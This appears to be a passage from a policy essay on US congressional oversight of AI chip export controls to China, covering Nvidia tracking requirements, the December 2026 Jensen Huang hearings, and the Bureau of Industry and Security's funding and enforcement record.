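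The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Democratic congressman Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. As a cosponsor, Foster is not a neutral witness, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software makes the association's doubts less plausible, at least for new chips.

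Foster's technical discussions with Nvidia look more like an effort to make the bill work than position-taking, since they took place in private. How Congress handles the three tracking options will reveal more. An attestation is a company's written assurance, and the dispute over Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed showed how little an assurance can settle. If the final law lets companies choose attestations over pings, its sponsors could say they had required tracking even if smuggled chips were not much easier to find.

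The AI OVERWATCH Act could also serve either a symbolic or a practical purpose. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) credits Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, with getting it into the defence bill. As first introduced in the House, the act would have let Congress review and block chip sales to China in much the same way as arms sales. To block an arms sale, Congress has to pass a resolution, which the president can veto. A similar procedure for chips might stop few sales, but the requirement to notify Congress could by itself deter a questionable one, and members would get a recorded vote each time.

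Committee votes are weaker evidence. According to LegiList, a House committee approved four export-control bills on April 22, 2026, by votes of 44 to 0, 44 to 0, 43 to 1 and 39 to 5. Votes this lopsided do not show which members care about the outcome. At least two of the bills deal with dull subjects, licensing efficiency and licence administration, which a member seeking only publicity would probably not have chosen.

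The Transparency Act is the clearest example of Congress following through. Mondaq's *New Legislation Expected to Increase Congressional Oversight of US Export Controls* says the act requires BIS to report to Congress on licensing, and warns companies to expect more publicity and government inquiries. The reports could help members check BIS's claims, but will also give them material for more speeches.

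### The December 2026 hearings

Jensen Huang's appearance before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 gave members an ideal opportunity to take public positions. According to Hendrix, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told viewers who were looking for bipartisanship that they had found it. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI against the United States. Almost nobody disagrees with that, so she took no political risk by saying it.

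Taken literally, Scott's demand to slam the door on chips going to China means the controls succeed only if no chips are smuggled, a standard no export control would meet. His opening statement suggested no other way to tell whether the controls were working.

But the hearing also produced information. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, having said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. When Senator Mike Rounds asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, Huang replied that Megaspeed had seemed not to want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes during inspections. Scott also demanded that Nvidia preserve its records, which will matter more than his speech if the committee uses them.

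Two days earlier, House members had questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. They had little reason to perform without cameras, so the length of that session is better evidence that some members wanted facts. But both sessions focused on one company and its chief executive. Warren asked why the government had let Huang put security at risk, and to answer that, Congress will need to question BIS with similar persistence.

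### Whether the money matched the speeches

BIS cannot enforce the controls without agents, and for several years its funding lagged behind politicians' rhetoric on China. In late 2023, Raimondo said the bureau needed more money for enforcement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker* reports that Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted BIS to reform itself before Congress gave it more money. He also wanted to let the bureau charge licence fees to fund enforcement, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the law prohibits such fees.

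McCaul may have been sincere in setting his condition, since he thought BIS was approving exports it should have refused. But the condition kept the bureau short of staff while Congress was asking it to do more. In 2025 the Trump administration cut BIS's funding by $20 million. Selinger, a trade journalist, reports that the cut left BIS with $171 million, 10.5 percent less than the year before, and that Senate Democrats objected.

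A few months later, in June 2025, Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) head Jeffrey Kessler asked Congress for $303 million, according to Nimitz Tech, a newsletter on technology policy. The request was the largest in the bureau's history and 77 percent more than its budget that year. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) says each enforcement officer was handling an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, far more than officers at comparable agencies.

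Kessler argued that penalties could effectively pay for enforcement. Penalties for 2025 totaled $324 million, nearly twice the bureau's budget, and in February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for exporting chipmaking equipment to a listed company. But penalty totals depend on a few large cases, so they are an unreliable way to fund salaries.

BIS says it has greatly increased its enforcement staff in 2026. But in July the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to BIS about staffing, enforcement and a slowdown in new regulations. BIS also has to fund tariff investigations. Torres Trade Law reports that Kessler has asked for another $20 million for the unit that handles them, the same amount that the administration took from BIS in 2025.

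By this test, both branches cared less about enforcement than their speeches suggested until at least mid-2025. The large funding request and the recent penalties are hard to dismiss as show, because the money pays for investigations that most voters will never hear about. But more agents will not help much if the administration stops updating the Entity List for the sake of a truce. CSIS found that six of the seven export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 involved violations related to the list.

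### Goals, measures and review dates

Tang and Tran ask what end state the controls should produce and how officials should measure success. One proposal would require officials issuing a rule to answer both questions by stating a goal, choosing a measure they will publish and setting a date to compare the measure with the goal.

Officials could start with the November 2026 rule, because BIS has already said the rule should make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on rented chips. They could estimate how much compute those companies were renting in Southeast Asia before the rule, and forecast how much they would rent a year later with and without it. Officials could not adjust the forecast afterwards to suit the result, although it would not show for certain what would have happened without the rule. If renting had barely fallen by the review date, they would have to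 fix the rule, replace it or explain why they were keeping it.

The main objection to publishing the measures is that it would help people evade the controls. If BIS described which shipments it finds suspicious, smugglers would change their routes. If it announced that it wanted to delay Chinese AI by a year, Beijing would know how much time it had to make up. Officials may also have classified sources that they cannot reveal even indirectly.

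This is a good argument for keeping methods secret, but a weaker one for publishing nothing. Exporters already have to know the performance thresholds, and Nvidia used them to design the A800. Smugglers know what they have shipped, so they would learn little from a national estimate published months later. BIS could give Congress the details in confidence. Private researchers already publish estimates of smuggling based on public trade figures.

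Officials may have a stronger reason to resist because a published goal limits how they can use a control. They could not easily trade away a rule that was meeting its target, or claim that a failing one had a different purpose. A review date can also become a deadline for bargaining. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on January 10, 2027, and what happens then will probably depend more on relations with Beijing than on how many Chinese firms have used the suspension to buy American technology.
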